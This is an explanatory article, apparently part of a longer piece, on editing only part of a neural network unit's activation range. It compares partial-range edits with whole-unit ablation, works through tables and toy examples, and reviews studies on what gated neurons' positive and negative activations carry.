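# Editing only part of a unit's activation range in neural networks

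## What is a partial-range edit, and how does it differ from ablating a whole unit?

A neural network turns its input into an output through many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do, often by changing one while the network runs and watching the output. A unit is any single number inside the network that researchers can read and change in this way, and its activation is its value on a given input. The standard test is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation on every input. A partial-range edit changes the activation only when it falls in a chosen range, such as below zero or above some limit.

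Suppose a unit is strongly positive on legal text and strongly negative just after an opening bracket. Ablating the whole unit may make the model worse both at handling contracts and at closing brackets, and the result wouldn't show which activation values mattered for which task. Editing only the negative values would separate the two effects, provided that the two roles fall on opposite sides of zero.

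### The numbers inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call that vector the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and every layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output back in. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write one step of this as

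z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and m_l is the output of an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately.

Neurons are the middle numbers of an MLP layer. In the plain version, the layer multiplies its input x by a matrix to get several thousand numbers, passes each through a nonlinear function φ, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream:

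MLP(x) = W_down · φ(W_up · x)

A neuron applies the activation function φ to its pre-activation to produce its activation. It then adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream. An edit that changes the activation by Δ therefore changes the stream by Δ·w, always along the same line.

The choice of φ determines whether a neuron can output negative values. The older ReLU, max(x, 0), turns every negative pre-activation into zero. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a smooth alternative, GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The similar SiLU, also known as Swish, is x·σ(x), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For large positive x, all three functions return roughly x, but a pre-activation of −2 gives 0 under ReLU, about −0.05 under GELU and about −0.24 under SiLU. GELU has a minimum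 of about −0.17 and SiLU of about −0.28, and both rise back towards zero as x falls further.

In a GELU or SiLU model, negative pre-activations produce small but nonzero outputs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) points out that this negative region carries both signal and gradient (the slope that training follows), and that many studies of neurons still look only at large positive values, a habit left over from ReLU.

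Most large open models now use a further variation. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested MLP layers in which each neuron's activation is the product of a gate value g, passed through a function such as SiLU, and a second linear value u.

activation = SiLU(g) · u

Shazeer found that these gated layers predicted text better than plain ones, but offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". The SiLU version, SwiGLU, later became the standard layer in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

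Gating makes "the negative side of a neuron" ambiguous, because the tokens with a negative gate value are not the same set as the tokens with a negative activation. With g = 3 and u = −2, the gate is wide open and the activation is about −5.7. With g = −1 and u = 2, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about −0.5. With g = −1 and u = −2, the gate value is negative but the activation is positive. Kong and colleagues edit the gate value before it goes through SiLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, instead split neurons by the sign of the activation and count each neuron as two features, one per sign.

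People also edit units other than MLP neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the hidden state, which is one entry of the residual stream vector. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so the model would behave exactly the same if one rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. Nothing in the linear arithmetic gives a single coordinate a meaning of its own, whereas the activation function φ acts on each MLP neuron separately.

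Researchers also construct units, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active parts out of many thousands, in the hope that each part will track a single concept. Each part is called an SAE feature. In the usual designs, a feature's activation is never negative and is exactly zero on most tokens. Neurons are still useful units of study, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

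A direction in the residual stream can serve as a unit too. Take a vector r of length one. The projection of the stream x onto it is the single number p = r·x, which measures how far x points along r. To change that number to p′ and leave the rest of the vector as it was, compute

x′ = x + (p′ − p)·r

Setting p′ to zero removes the direction altogether. Any rule for editing a single number works on p, so one can also clamp or cap the direction. Capping is one way to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by editing its activations while it runs.

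### Replacing the activation everywhere

Three replacements account for most ablation studies. Write h(x) for the unit's activation on input x and h′ for the value after the edit.

- Zero ablation sets h′ = 0. The researcher is asking how the model does when this unit contributes nothing.
- Mean ablation sets h′ = E[h(X)], the unit's average over some dataset. Here the question is how the model does when the unit stays at its usual level and only its variation is gone.
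- Resample ablation sets h′ = h(x̃), where x̃ is some other input drawn at random. The question becomes how the model does when the unit holds a realistic value that has nothing to do with the input at hand.

All of these methods stop the unit's value from depending on the input, which is the condition that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set for removing a unit's influence in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. The condition doesn't specify what value to use, and people disagree about the choice. Zero is easy, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) concedes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state, even though the paper uses zero in its main experiments. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) objects that an intermediate value of exactly zero can be rare enough to act as a strong signal, and argues for the mean because it would be the best general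 guess at a value one was not allowed to see.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can also be a problem, because the unit may never take that value. For example, a unit that is always either −3 or +3 has a mean of 0. McGrath and colleagues prefer resampling for this sort of reason, since every replacement is then a value the network produces. Resampling adds noise, so they drew replacements from 15 other prompts and averaged the resulting effects. This is different from inserting the average activation once, because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

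Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the clearest account of what is at stake. They take the purpose of ablation to be a specific question: how well could the model have done on this task without the component? Replacing an activation can then hurt in two ways. It deletes information that later layers were using. It can also spoof them, by inserting a value that looks like evidence of some other input, or one that clashes with everything else in the stream. Only the deletion measures how much the unit mattered. Their remedy is to search for the constant a* that does the least damage:

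a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with h set to a, original model)]

Of all replacements that ignore the input, the best constant does the least damage on average, so any extra damage from using zero, the mean or resampling must come from spoofing. In practice, the choice of value changes the measured damage a good deal.

Ablation can also underestimate how much a component contributes. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss, and later MLP layers suppressed the top answer less than usual. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred token. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component contributed little, and the same is true of partial-range edits.

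Despite these problems, whole-unit replacement is still common in late 2026. For example, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a model's remarks about being tested by fixing thousands of chosen neurons at a mean value on every token.

### Changing the activation in one range only

A partial-range edit needs a range R and a replacement rule f:

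h′ = f(h) if h is in R; otherwise h′ = h

Haider and colleagues write their method in this form and leave f open, so that it can zero the value, scale it or clamp it. Whole-unit ablation with a constant is the special case where R is the entire number line, so the unit's value no longer depends on its input. With any smaller R, the value still depends on the input, but the edit changes the function that relates them.

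The different edits in the literature come from different choices of R and f.

- One-sign clamp. R is everything below zero and f gives zero, so h′ = max(h, 0). The mirror image, min(h, 0), removes the positive side.
- Band masking. R runs from a lower limit to an upper one, and f gives zero.
- Cap. R is everything above a limit c and f gives c, so h′ = min(h, c).
- Floor. R is everything below c and f gives c, so h′ = max(h, c). A clamp that removes negatives is just a floor at zero.
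- Tail clipping. This is a cap or a floor with the limit set so far out that only rare, extreme activations reach it.
- Damping within a range. R is a band and f(h) = α·h, with α between 0 and 1. Masking is the case α = 0.

An edit's effect depends on both the rule and where the researcher applies it. Kong and colleagues apply the one-sign clamp to pre-activations. In a ReLU network this would do nothing, since ReLU already sets negative values to zero. In a SiLU network, clamping a pre-activation of −2 changes it by 2 but changes SiLU's output by only 0.24, and a gated neuron then multiplies that 0.24 by u. The same clamp on a gated neuron's final activation could set a value of −5.7 to zero.

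Band masking needs someone to choose the band. Haider and colleagues collect a unit's activations on examples of one concept, say news stories about sport, compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and set

R = [μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If the activations follow a bell curve, this range holds almost 99% of them. The condition tests only the activation's value, so if a business story puts the unit inside the range, the edit masks that activation just as it would for a sports story. How selective the edit is depends entirely on how little the concepts' activations overlap on that unit.

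They also propose a softer rule, adaptive damping, which multiplies the activation by a factor that grows with its distance from μ:

f(h) = β · (|h − μ| / 2.5σ) · h

The factor is zero at the centre of the band, so activations there become zero. It rises to β, set to 0.5, at the edges. For a band from 1 to 2, an activation of 1.5 becomes 0 and one of 1.9 becomes 0.76.

These edits differ in the information they leave for later layers. After a cap at 2, a value of 2 still means "2 or more", and only the excess is lost. After a clamp at zero, the difference between −2 and −0.5 is lost, but a zero still marks a token on which the unit was not positive. Band masking can também change the order of activations. If the band runs from 1 to 2, an activation of 0.99 stays the same, but 1.01 drops to zero, below values that were originally smaller. A masked token also becomes indistinguishable from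 one on which the unit really was at zero. In Li and Janson's terms, this allows spoofing, so damage from a masked band need not come from deletion alone.

### Five activations, edited every way

Suppose a unit takes the values −2, −0.5, 0.3, 1.5 and 6 on five tokens. Their mean is 1.06. The last column of the table shows the total absolute change each edit makes to the five values.

| Edit | Values afterwards | Total absolute change |
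|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10.3 |
| Mean ablation | 1.06 on every token | 10.76 |
| Resample ablation from the same five values | varies with the draw | 14.4 on average |
| One-sign clamp, negatives to zero | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 6 | 2.5 |
| One-sign clamp, positives to zero | −2, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 7.8 |
| Band masking, 1 to 2 | −2, −0.5, 0.3, 0, 6 | 1.5 |
| Damping by half, 1 to 2 | −2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.75, 6 | 0.75 |
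| Cap at 2 | −2, −0.5, 0.3, 1.5, 2 | 4 |
| Floor at −1 | −1, −0.5, 0.3, 1.5, 6 | 1 |
| Tail clipping, cap at 5 | −2, −0.5, 0.3, 1.5, 5 | 1 |

Every partial-range edit in the table is smaller than every whole-unit ablation. Zero ablation moves each activation all the way to zero, while each of these partial-range edits moves only some of them part or all of the way there and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can't be larger than zero ablation. If masking a band does less harm than zeroing the unit, the reason may be that the band contains the right values to edit, or it may be that masking changes the activations less.

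The number of tokens an edit changes is a poor guide to its size. Capping the unit at 2 changes one token's activation by 4, while clamping the negatives changes two tokens' activations by a total of 2.5. There is also no single correct way to add up the changes. By total absolute change, zeroing this unit is a slightly smaller edit than fixing it at its mean (10.3 against 10.76). The order reverses if each change is squared first (about 42.6 for zero and 37.0 for the mean), because the mean is always the constant with the smallest total squared change. The effect on the residual stream also depends on the length of the neuron's output vector, so equal activation changes in two neurons can affect the model by very different amounts.

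Whole-unit and partial-range edits also differ less for some units. Take an SAE feature with activations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Zeroing the whole feature changes only the last token, by 5, because the other four are already at zero. Mean ablation sets all five tokens to 1. It subtracts 4 from the token where the feature was on and adds 1 to each of the four where it was off, for a total absolute change of 8, so it introduces a small amount of the feature where there was none. For a unit that is never negative and usually off, a partial-range edit differs from zero ablation only if it treats some positive values differently from others, for instance by masking the weak ones or capping the strong ones. The two methods can differ much more for a unit that is active on nearly every token and takes both signs.

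All of these edits rest on a guess that different parts of a unit's activation range do different jobs. If that is right, editing the correct part should damage the target function as much as full ablation does while leaving most other abilities intact, and it should do this better than an edit of the same size elsewhere in the range. If the guess is wrong, narrowing the range just gives a weaker ablation.

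## Do different parts of a unit's range carry different information?

A gated neuron's positive and negative activations largely carry different information, and simple algebra explains why. The evidence is more mixed for activations of the same sign. Strong and weak activations of one neuron often come from different inputs, and a unit's typical value can shift with the topic of a text, but neither fact shows that a network uses separate bands of values for separate concepts.

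*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) stated what became the dominant view in the field, that neurons are a poor unit for human understanding because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If unrelated inputs like these fell in different parts of a neuron's range, one could separate them by activation value alone.

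### Two input directions and one output vector

In a gated neuron's activation, SiLU(g)·u, the gate value g = w_gate·x and the linear value u = w_up·x come from the same input vector x through two different weight vectors, w_gate and w_up. When g is large and positive, the activation is close to the plain product g·u. Any product of two numbers is also a difference of two squares:

g·u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

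The first square depends only on how far x points along the sum of the weight vectors, w_up + w_gate, and the second only on how far it points along their difference, w_up − w_gate. The activation is therefore positive when x lies more along the sum and negative when it lies more along the difference. With g = 3 and u = 2, the squares are 25 and 1, and the formula gives 6. With u = −2, the squares are 1 and 25, and it gives −6. (With SiLU, the exact values are 5.72 and −5.72.) Shabalin and Piotrowski call the sum and the difference the neuron's positive and negative effective encoders.

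Suppose, as a toy case, that x has only two entries, with g equal to the first and u equal to the second.

| Input x | g + u | g − u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 8.57 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 6 | −8.57 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (−3, −3) | −6 | 0 | 0.43 |
| (−3, 3) | 0 | −6 | −0.43 |

The inputs (3, 3) and (3, −3) are at right angles, yet each produces an extreme activation. Their sum, (6, 0), gives an activation of zero. When inputs that push a neuron to opposite extremes occur on the same token, they cancel, so the neuron can't signal both at once.

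In the bottom two rows, the negative gate value brings the activation close to zero, whereas a plain product would give 9 and −9. Strong activations therefore come from only two kinds of input, one for each sign. Clamping negative gate values, as Kong and colleagues do, would change only the bottom two rows and leave both strong activations unchanged.

In real models, too, the effective encoders are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of the sum and the difference is |w_up|² − |w_gate|², which is zero only if w_up and w_gate have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the near-orthogonality to w_gate and w_up being nearly orthogonal to each other, but that isn't quite sufficient. If the two vectors were perpendicular but one was twice as long as the other, the absolute cosine similarity of the effective encoders would be 0.6, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same line.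 The angle between w_gate and w_up matters because if the two vectors were identical, u would always equal g and the activation could never be negative.

Positive and negative activations share the neuron's single output vector w, so positive activations add a multiple of w and negative ones add a multiple of −w. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". If adding w makes some word more likely, adding −w will tend to make it less likely. The two halves of a gated neuron's range therefore respond to different inputs but have opposite effects.

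A plain GELU or SiLU neuron has only one weight vector, so it has no such split. A negative pre-activation just means the input points the other way along the same line.

### What each sign responds to

The algebra shows that the two signs can detect different things. It doesn't show that either sign detects anything a person would recognise.

The sparsity result from Arora and colleagues led Shabalin and Piotrowski to ask what learned features add to raw neurons, so they compared sign-split neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In one large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neurons that had any matching feature typically had two, one for each sign (median 2, mean 2.5). This is limited evidence that the two signs carry different information, because transcoder features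 are never negative, so copying a neuron that takes both signs requires two of them anyway. It does suggest that both signs affect the layer's output enough for the transcoder to learn to copy them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran a sorting test, which scores a unit by how easily the texts that activate it can be distinguished from texts that activate other units. A unit with a single meaning should have recognisable examples. They compared individual sign-split neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with features from a public transcoder, using fully automated scoring. They used two sets of texts, one drawn only from a unit's strongest activations and the other from quantiles of its whole distribution, so that weaker activations counted too.

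Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but fell noticeably behind them on samples from the whole range. The top of each half is therefore about as easy to interpret as a learned feature, and the rest of the half is harder to interpret.

This comparison doesn't include unsplit neurons, so it can't show how much of the interpretability comes from separating the signs. The two kinds of unit also activate at different rates. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a transcoder feature that matches a neuron activates only about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the same contexts, and that the neuron's value predicts very well when the feature will be active. The whole range of such a feature therefore corresponds roughly to the upper part of its neuron's range. Some of the neurons' disadvantage may come from being active more often, which brings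 in more weak and ambiguous examples.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata contrasts this with 2023, when the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric. Both the models and the tools improved in between, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the signs.

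The 90% figure also depends on how far down the range one looks. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises against treating the number as precise. One neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron starts out detecting one thing and picks up related ones during training, as when a detector for the letters "iy" came to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

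If that explanation is right, the lower part of a neuron's range covers the same subject as the upper part, but more broadly. The sorting test can't show whether it is right, because examples ranging from the Titanic to steam engines would be hard to match to one unit even if they shared a theme. No one has independently checked the 90% figure yet. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study that will test it.

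One can also judge a neuron by what it contributes instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" to two unrelated answers, the name of the password cracker John the Ripper and the name of the man who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function. Only its negative activations occur with the gate open, so it adds −w when it supplies "John", and anyone who looked only at large positive activations would miss its main role.

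The test only concerns what a neuron adds at once, so a neuron could still pass if it used its two signs to add one concept on some tokens and a different one on others. The result fits well with each sign having its own function, but it gives little evidence about whether bands of weak and strong values within the same sign have different functions.

### Strong and weak activations

Most methods for describing neurons have relied on the inputs that activate them most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those inputs account for most of what a neuron does. They zeroed neurons one at a time in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They defined a neuron's impact on each image as the absolute change this caused in the model's accuracy and its loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are). They then ranked the images by the neuron's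 activation and added up the impact, starting with the highest activation.

| Share of images, strongest activations first | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% |

Images that activate a neuron strongly have more impact per image. The top 0.2% of images account for over seven times their proportional share of the impact, but they are so few that most of the total comes from other images. One popular method for describing neurons used only the top 15 images, which accounted for about 0.26% of a neuron's impact. Impact was more concentrated in later layers, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it in the last group of layers, compared with 12% in the first.

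The weaker activations also came from different kinds of image. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high values and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responded to different types of bird at different levels. The first neuron is the best example in this literature of two concepts in two activation ranges of the same sign, though snow and dogs may be partly related, since sled dogs often appear in snowy photographs.

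Two years later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion for a language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. They report that most of a neuron's downstream influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on every forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Zeroing the weakest activations is a kind of band masking in which the band surrounds zero and its width changes from token to token.

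Finding the weakest 92.2% of neurons means comparing different neurons on the same token, while finding a 97th percentile means comparing one neuron's activations across tokens. A neuron that usually has large activations would be kept when the weakest 92.2% are removed, on ordinary tokens as well as on its extreme ones. The small rise in loss therefore shows that the model depends mainly on a few neurons for each token, but only the percentile result concerns different parts of a single neuron's range.

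The 92.2% figure doesn't hold exactly in other models either. inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest 21.5%. Goodfire's procedure also left untouched one expert that handles every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculated that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, although 12% would have been enough with a better ranking. Weak activations are still the majority in all these models, but a smaller majority than 92.2%.

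Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned more aggressively, with around 50 sign-split neurons per layer, which badly distorted Gemma 3 4B's predictions. Training one linear map on the pruned output repaired most of the damage, and the predictions then matched the original model's more closely than a transcoder's did. A fixed correction to the strong activations can therefore supply at least part of what the weak ones contribute.

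In ResNet-50 a neuron's effect is spread across its range, while in a 2026 language model it is concentrated at the extremes. At least three differences between the measurements may explain this. Oikarinen and Weng averaged each neuron over all positions in an image, which dilutes a strong response in one corner. They also added up absolute effects, so thousands of tiny changes, both helpful and harmful, increased the measured impact of the weak activations. And ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so its neurons had no negative activations. The newer result is the better guide to gated neurons in language models, but it covers only one model from one company.

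### A bell curve for each concept

Haider and colleagues instead describe several concepts lying in bands along a single unit's activation range. The units they studied are coordinates of the hidden state rather than MLP neurons. For each labelled text, such as a news story about world affairs, sport, business or technology, they recorded each unit's activation once, so they could plot a separate distribution for each label.

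Each distribution looked roughly like a bell curve. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average skewness (which is zero for a symmetric distribution) was within 0.01 of zero on all five datasets. The average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, ranged from 3.2 to 4.0, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A value close to 4 means noticeably more extreme activations than a normal distribution has, though Haider and colleagues call the distributions nearly identical to normal.

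They also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, meaning the largest difference in the fraction of values below any one point. They rescaled each unit's activations, compared them with a standard bell curve and accepted any gap up to 0.1. Between 91% and almost 100% of the units in Llama passed, and between 94% and 100% in GPT-2.

A limit of 0.1 is lenient enough to pass a unit whose values for one concept form two separate humps. If the humps are centred on −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, the unit's largest gap from a bell curve is only about 0.05. But its kurtosis would be about 2.2, and the reported averages are all above 3, so two-humped units are probably not the norm, though the averages could still include some.

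Whether a unit has separate bands for different concepts depends on how far apart their curves are, not on whether each curve is bell-shaped. A unit with exactly the same distribution for every concept could pass all of these tests. Each coordinate of the residual stream is a sum of many small contributions from earlier layers, and such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever they represent.

Haider and colleagues measured how well activations separate pairs of concepts using pairwise AUROC, the probability that a random activation from one concept is higher than one from another. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 (or 0) means complete separation. They converted this value into a degree of overlap for each pair.

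| Model and dataset | Pairs that overlap by less than 25% | Pairs that overlap by more than 75% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia topics | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT, emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| BERT, news | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2, emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2, news | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |
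| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 17.9% | 28.1% |

The "minimal overlap" reported in the paper's abstract fairly describes BERT on encyclopedia topics, but little else. In Llama, about three quarters of the emotion pairs overlap by more than half. BERT and GPT-2 had also been fine-tuned to predict these labels, whereas Llama was given only a few examples in its prompt. The cleanest separation therefore appears in models that had been trained to distinguish these categories.

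For GPT-2 and Llama, the researchers recorded activations on the last token, just before the model produced the label, and mostly in the second-to-last layer. For Llama, they also kept only texts that the model had classified correctly. The bands may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give more than how it represents sport or business while reading ordinary text. In GPT-2's early layers, the curves overlapped heavily, and they began to separate only around layer 5 or 6 of 12.

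Separation also varied between units. Haider and colleagues ranked units by their average absolute activation on a concept and found that overlap was lowest among the top-ranked units and increased down the ranking. But of two GPT-2 units that ranked in the top 5% for every news category, one had partly separate curves and the other had curves that coincided. A unit with a large constant value will rank highly for every concept even if it carries no information about any of them. The researchers count a unit as polysemantic if it ranks highly for more than one concept, so their estimate of how common polysemantic units are may be too high.

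Moderate separation is also of limited use. Suppose the activations for two concepts follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart. A random activation from the higher concept will exceed one from the lower 92% of the time, but a band that extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of one concept's mean will still contain 69% of the other's activations. Reducing that to 7% requires means four standard deviations apart.

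### Two halves or several bands?

Both accounts could be right, because the researchers measured different kinds of unit. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that these kinds should differ. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in MLP neurons, partly because interference would create too much noise if superposition happened everywhere. The argument rests on toy models and one method of breaking down a model's parameters, so it isn't proof, but it fits both sets of measurements.

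Superposition in the stream would also produce Haider and colleagues' curves, without bands. If each concept has its own direction, each shifts a given coordinate by a fixed amount, and everything else in the text adds noise, which gives one bell curve per concept, with different centres. A randomly chosen direction would usually show the same pattern, because two groups of vectors with different averages will have different averages along almost any line. So we can conclude from a shift in a unit's typical value that the concept affects that unit, but not that later layers treat a particular range of values as a code for the concept.

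The text samples from the same study seem to change gradually in content across a unit's range, rather than fall into separate groups. For one Llama unit, technology stories near the middle of the technology band were about chips and processors. Stories near the top of the band mentioned subscription plans and stock exchanges, and stories near the bottom mentioned marathon runners and soldiers. The language model that summarised these samples knew which part of the band each text came from, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

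For an MLP neuron there is a further objection to bands. Every activation of one sign adds the same vector w, only in different amounts. A value of 1 and a value of 5 can't add different concepts to the stream directly. They can have different meanings only if later layers react differently to small and large amounts. That is possible but it takes more machinery. With ReLU, a later layer can isolate the positive side of a value p with one neuron, max(p, 0). To respond only between 1 and 2 it needs three, for example

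max(p − 1, 0) − 2·max(p − 1.5, 0) + max(p − 2, 0)

which rises from zero at 1 to a peak at 1.5, falls back to zero at 2 and stays there.

When a neuron's activations of one sign have several roles, their size may not distinguish those roles. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single dominant role, and that when a neuron has several, the roles differ in how the neuron interacts with other parts of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that a polysemantic neuron's activations fall into clusters, each defined by a small set of neurons that are active together. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active and no dedicated "red" neuron was. In both accounts, an activation of 2 could belong to either of two roles, and identifying which would require looking at other neurons. Oikarinen and Weng's snow-and-dogs neuron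 is an exception, because its activation value does help distinguish its roles.

The case for splitting at zero is much stronger than for splitting anywhere else, at least in gated neurons. Zero is the boundary in every such neuron because of the algebra, whatever the data, whereas the edges of a band depend on a particular set of labelled texts, each with exactly one label. Suppose that business stories shift a coordinate by 1 and sports stories shift it by −0.5. If the shifts add up, a story about a football club's finances would land near 0.5, which is the centre of neither band and could easily be the centre of a third.

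## What breaks when only the negative side of a neuron is removed?

Clamping the negative gate values of about 1% of a language model's neurons can reduce its score on a grammar test almost to chance while leaving most of its other abilities fairly intact. Kong and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and a much weaker effect in Qwen3 8B. This is good evidence that these models use the negative side of certain neurons, but weaker evidence that the negative side specialises in grammar, because the study didn't test grammar after removing the positive side of the same neurons.

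### What a negative gate value still passes on

SiLU turns a gate value of −0.5 into about −0.19 and a gate value of −4 into about −0.07. If two tokens have these gate values and the neuron's second linear value u is 5 on both, the activations are about −0.94 and −0.36, so later layers receive different amounts of the neuron's output vector. GELU approaches zero faster as the gate value becomes more negative, giving about −0.15 at −0.5 and −0.0001 at −4.

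SiLU doesn't preserve the order of negative inputs. As the input falls below about −1.28, the output rises back towards zero, so gate values of −0.5 and −2.5 both give −0.19. Before the multiplication by u, the outputs for any two negative gate values differ by at most 0.28, however far apart the gate values are.

The smooth functions also let training shape the negative region. Under ReLU, a negative pre-activation receives no gradient, so training on that token does not push it toward −1 rather than −3. Kong and colleagues compared a neuron from OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, with one from Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU. The OPT neuron's pre-activations formed one broad peak below zero with a slightly lumpy positive tail. In the Pythia neuron, the lumps were mostly among the negative values. They report that this difference between ReLU and non-ReLU models is general, as one would expect if training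 only organises values that can affect the output.

### Wasserstein neurons

The clamped neurons were far from typical. Kong and colleagues chose the ones whose pre-activations looked least like a bell curve, using a measure from Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*. To score a neuron, one runs text through the model, records the neuron's pre-activation on every token, and rescales these values to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the result and a standard bell curve:

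W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a fraction z of the neuron's pre-activations fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for the bell curve. W is the average distance the neuron's values would have to move to form a bell curve. A randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B had a W of 0.05, while one of the irregular neurons had a W of 0.52. A neuron that took only two values, equally often, would have a W of 0.54. Sawmya and colleagues named the neurons with high W Wasserstein neurons.

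The proposed function of Wasserstein neurons, which have odd-shaped distributions, is to separate very similar inputs. Mapping difficulty measures this separation directly. For each of many token pairs, it divides the difference between the neuron's pre-activations by the distance between the input vectors, after rescaling both, and then averages the ratios. Mapping difficulty and the Wasserstein score mostly pick the same neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 67% to 83% of the neurons in the top 1% on either score were in the top 1% on both. Kong and colleagues got the same qualitative results when they selected neurons by mapping difficulty instead.

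They also noticed that in the weights that produce gate values, the irregularity of Wasserstein neurons lies mainly in the negative range, and chose these neurons for that reason. They therefore studied neurons whose negative side already looked unusual, so we shouldn't expect the same result from an ordinary neuron.

### The clamp and its two controls

The edit replaces the pre-activation a of each chosen neuron with a′ = max(a, 0) on every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% of neurons is about 143 of the 14,336 in each of the 32 layers.

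In a gated neuron, the pre-activation is the gate value, whose sign can differ from that of the final activation. Here, "the negative side" means the tokens on which the gate value is negative (the gate is closed), not the negative half of the neuron as Shabalin and Piotrowski define it.

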